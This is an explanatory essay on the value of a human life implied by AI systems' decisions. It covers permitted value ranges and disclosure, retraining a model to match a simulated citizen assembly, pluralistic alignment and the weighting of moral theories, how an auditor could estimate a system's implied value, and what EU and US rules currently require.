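The White House's 2003 guidance to agencies is a precedent for allowing a range of values. It gives the range where most estimates fall and lets each agency explain its choice. Suppose a regulator allowed AI systems to use anything from $8 million to $16 million per life. Moving $16 million from a system at the top of the range to one at the bottom would lose about one life and save two, for a net gain of one. If the lower limit were $500,000, the net gain would be about 31. The narrower range therefore still allows some waste, but much less.

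Companies that pay for safety themselves will tend to choose the lowest value in the permitted range. That value could then become common in practice, and the regulator would have to set it as carefully as a single shared value. Hospitals with fixed budgets would need to use a lower one, and could cite their budgets as the reason.

Disclosing the value a system places on human life requires less of its owner than adopting a shared value. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) reports that the delivery-vehicle company Nuro has said its driverless vehicles can put people's safety ahead of their cargo. This ranks the two but doesn't give an exchange rate, such as how much delay a Nuro vehicle will accept to avoid a small risk. Publishing such rates would let residents object to them and let two aid agencies find an exchange that benefits both, but it would also let a broker find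 the system that will accept a risk for the least in return. Owners could instead report their rates to a regulator in confidence, but then the people who bear the risk wouldn't learn them.

Allowing a range of values and disclosing the one each system uses seems better than setting one value for all systems, because it limits waste while leaving room for experiments and for good reasons to differ. An owner of several systems can move money between them, so it should start with one value and justify each exception.

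### Rewriting a model's values

Whoever chooses a value still has to get AI systems to apply it, which for a language model may mean retraining. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizen assembly, which imitates a group of ordinary people who discuss a question and then vote.

They wrote 15,932 questions, each of which asked for a choice between two of 373 outcomes. For every question, Llama 3.3 70B played ten Americans whose age, job, income and other details came from census data. Twice, a randomly chosen member made a short statement to the others, and then all ten voted. The researchers used about 80% of the questions to train a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to minimize

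loss = −p ln P(A) − (1 − p) ln P(B)

Here *p* is the share of the assembly that chose option A, and *P* is the probability that the model gives each answer. The loss is lowest when the two match, so if seven of ten members chose A, training pushed the model to answer A 70% of the time. A second term in the training kept the model's general language ability from changing much.

On the remaining questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 41.7% (worse than chance) to 79.6%. Its political bias also visibly decreased. This is good evidence that ordinary training can change a model's answers to forced choices, including ones it wasn't trained on.

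The small model learned to match a larger model's predictions of what Americans would say after two brief remarks. No citizens took part, so the result isn't evidence that the model adopted the public's values. The test questions used the same 373 outcomes as the training, so the small model had probably been trained on most of them in other pairs. A diagram in the paper shows the goal of valuing one American life the same as one Norwegian life, but the researchers didn't report exchange rates between lives after training or test the retrained model on a task such as triage.

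### Several moral views and one action

Researchers working on *pluralistic alignment* look for alternatives to training a model on one average view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three. An *Overton* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, a *steerable* model adopts whichever view someone specifies, and a *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

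Presenting several answers suits a system that advises people. An AI that drafts a brake standard could offer officials three versions, each with its cost per life saved. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues for keeping real conflicts of value visible in this way. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) says commercial pressure works against this because companies want products that behave consistently.

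A self-driving car approaching a pedestrian has to choose one action. If 70% of the public would want it to brake at a certain level of risk, a car designed to match the distribution of public opinion would brake in 70% of identical cases, and the pedestrian's safety would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is undesirable when a model's behavior needs tight control. Current models also don't reproduce people's disagreements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, in which models made nearly the same choice every time on questions that divided people.

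A steerable car could work, since it follows one moral view at a time, but somebody has to choose the view. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can either steal insulin, which is best on a utilitarian view, or wait, which is best if stealing is always wrong. No plan is best on both views, so the agent needs a further rule to decide between the views.

One such rule is to score each option under every moral theory and take a weighted average. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the weights should depend on the circumstances, since judging actions by their results is less useful when the results are hard to predict. They show that the combined ranking can then put one option above another that scores higher under every theory. Suppose two theories give option A scores of 10 and 2, and option B scores of 9 and 1. If the first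 theory gets a weight of 0.2 for A, whose results are uncertain, and 0.8 for B, with the second theory getting the remainder, then A averages 3.6 and B averages 7.4, so B ranks higher despite scoring lower under both theories.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls it impossible to align one system fairly with several parties. That seems too pessimistic when the parties disagree only about the dollar value of a life. If one person values a life at $8 million and another at $16 million, they can settle on $12 million, and both may find that tolerable. It is harder to compromise on whether a person's age should count at all.

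### What an audit would need

An auditor who wanted to find a system's implied value could start from the threshold formula for alarms and cars, but would need more than the code:

- a record of the options the system rejected, with their costs and risks
- evidence that its probabilities are accurate near the point where it acts
- the values it puts on time, injuries and anything else it trades against deaths
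- tests with the instructions and documents it receives in real use, repeated after every update

Accurate probabilities are the hardest to get. If a maneuver adds a 1 in 500,000 risk of a death, the shuttle would have to make it five million times, on average, to cause ten deaths. The auditor would have to rely on simulations and near misses, and report a range.

An auditor could estimate the value a language model implicitly places on a life by adapting the method that Reusens and colleagues used on hotel rooms. If adding a one-in-a-million risk of death to an option made the model less likely to choose it by the same amount as adding $12 to its cost, the implied value would be $12 million per life.

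The auditor should also vary the wording. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated when Mazeika's team translated the questions into six other languages, changed their punctuation and labels, and placed them among software records. But Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates can shift considerably while rankings barely change, so an audit has to compare the rates themselves. It also has to check more than whether decisions look right, because *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one domain, models with about the same accuracy differed greatly in how closely they followed an organization's way of deciding.

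### What current rules require

No AI law, technical standard or company safety framework appears to require an audit of this kind. The European Union's AI Act comes closest in scope. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. A company could document all of these for a medical alarm without calculating the value of a life implied by the alarm's threshold.

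Most of those duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed many of them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could help auditors compare how a system treats different groups.

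Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was meant partly to give companies the technical standards they need before the rules apply. The people writing those standards could still ask companies to report the implied value of a life wherever a system trades a risk of death against cost or time.

When a US agency uses AI to write a safety rule, Circular A-4 still directs it to explain the value of life in its analysis. Ascher notes that agencies must also give "a full analytical defense" of any model that informs a rule, though no court has yet decided what that means for a language model. Ascher suggests that advocates press the Department of Transportation to disclose when it has used AI. Outsiders would then know which rules to check for a value of life that nobody chose.
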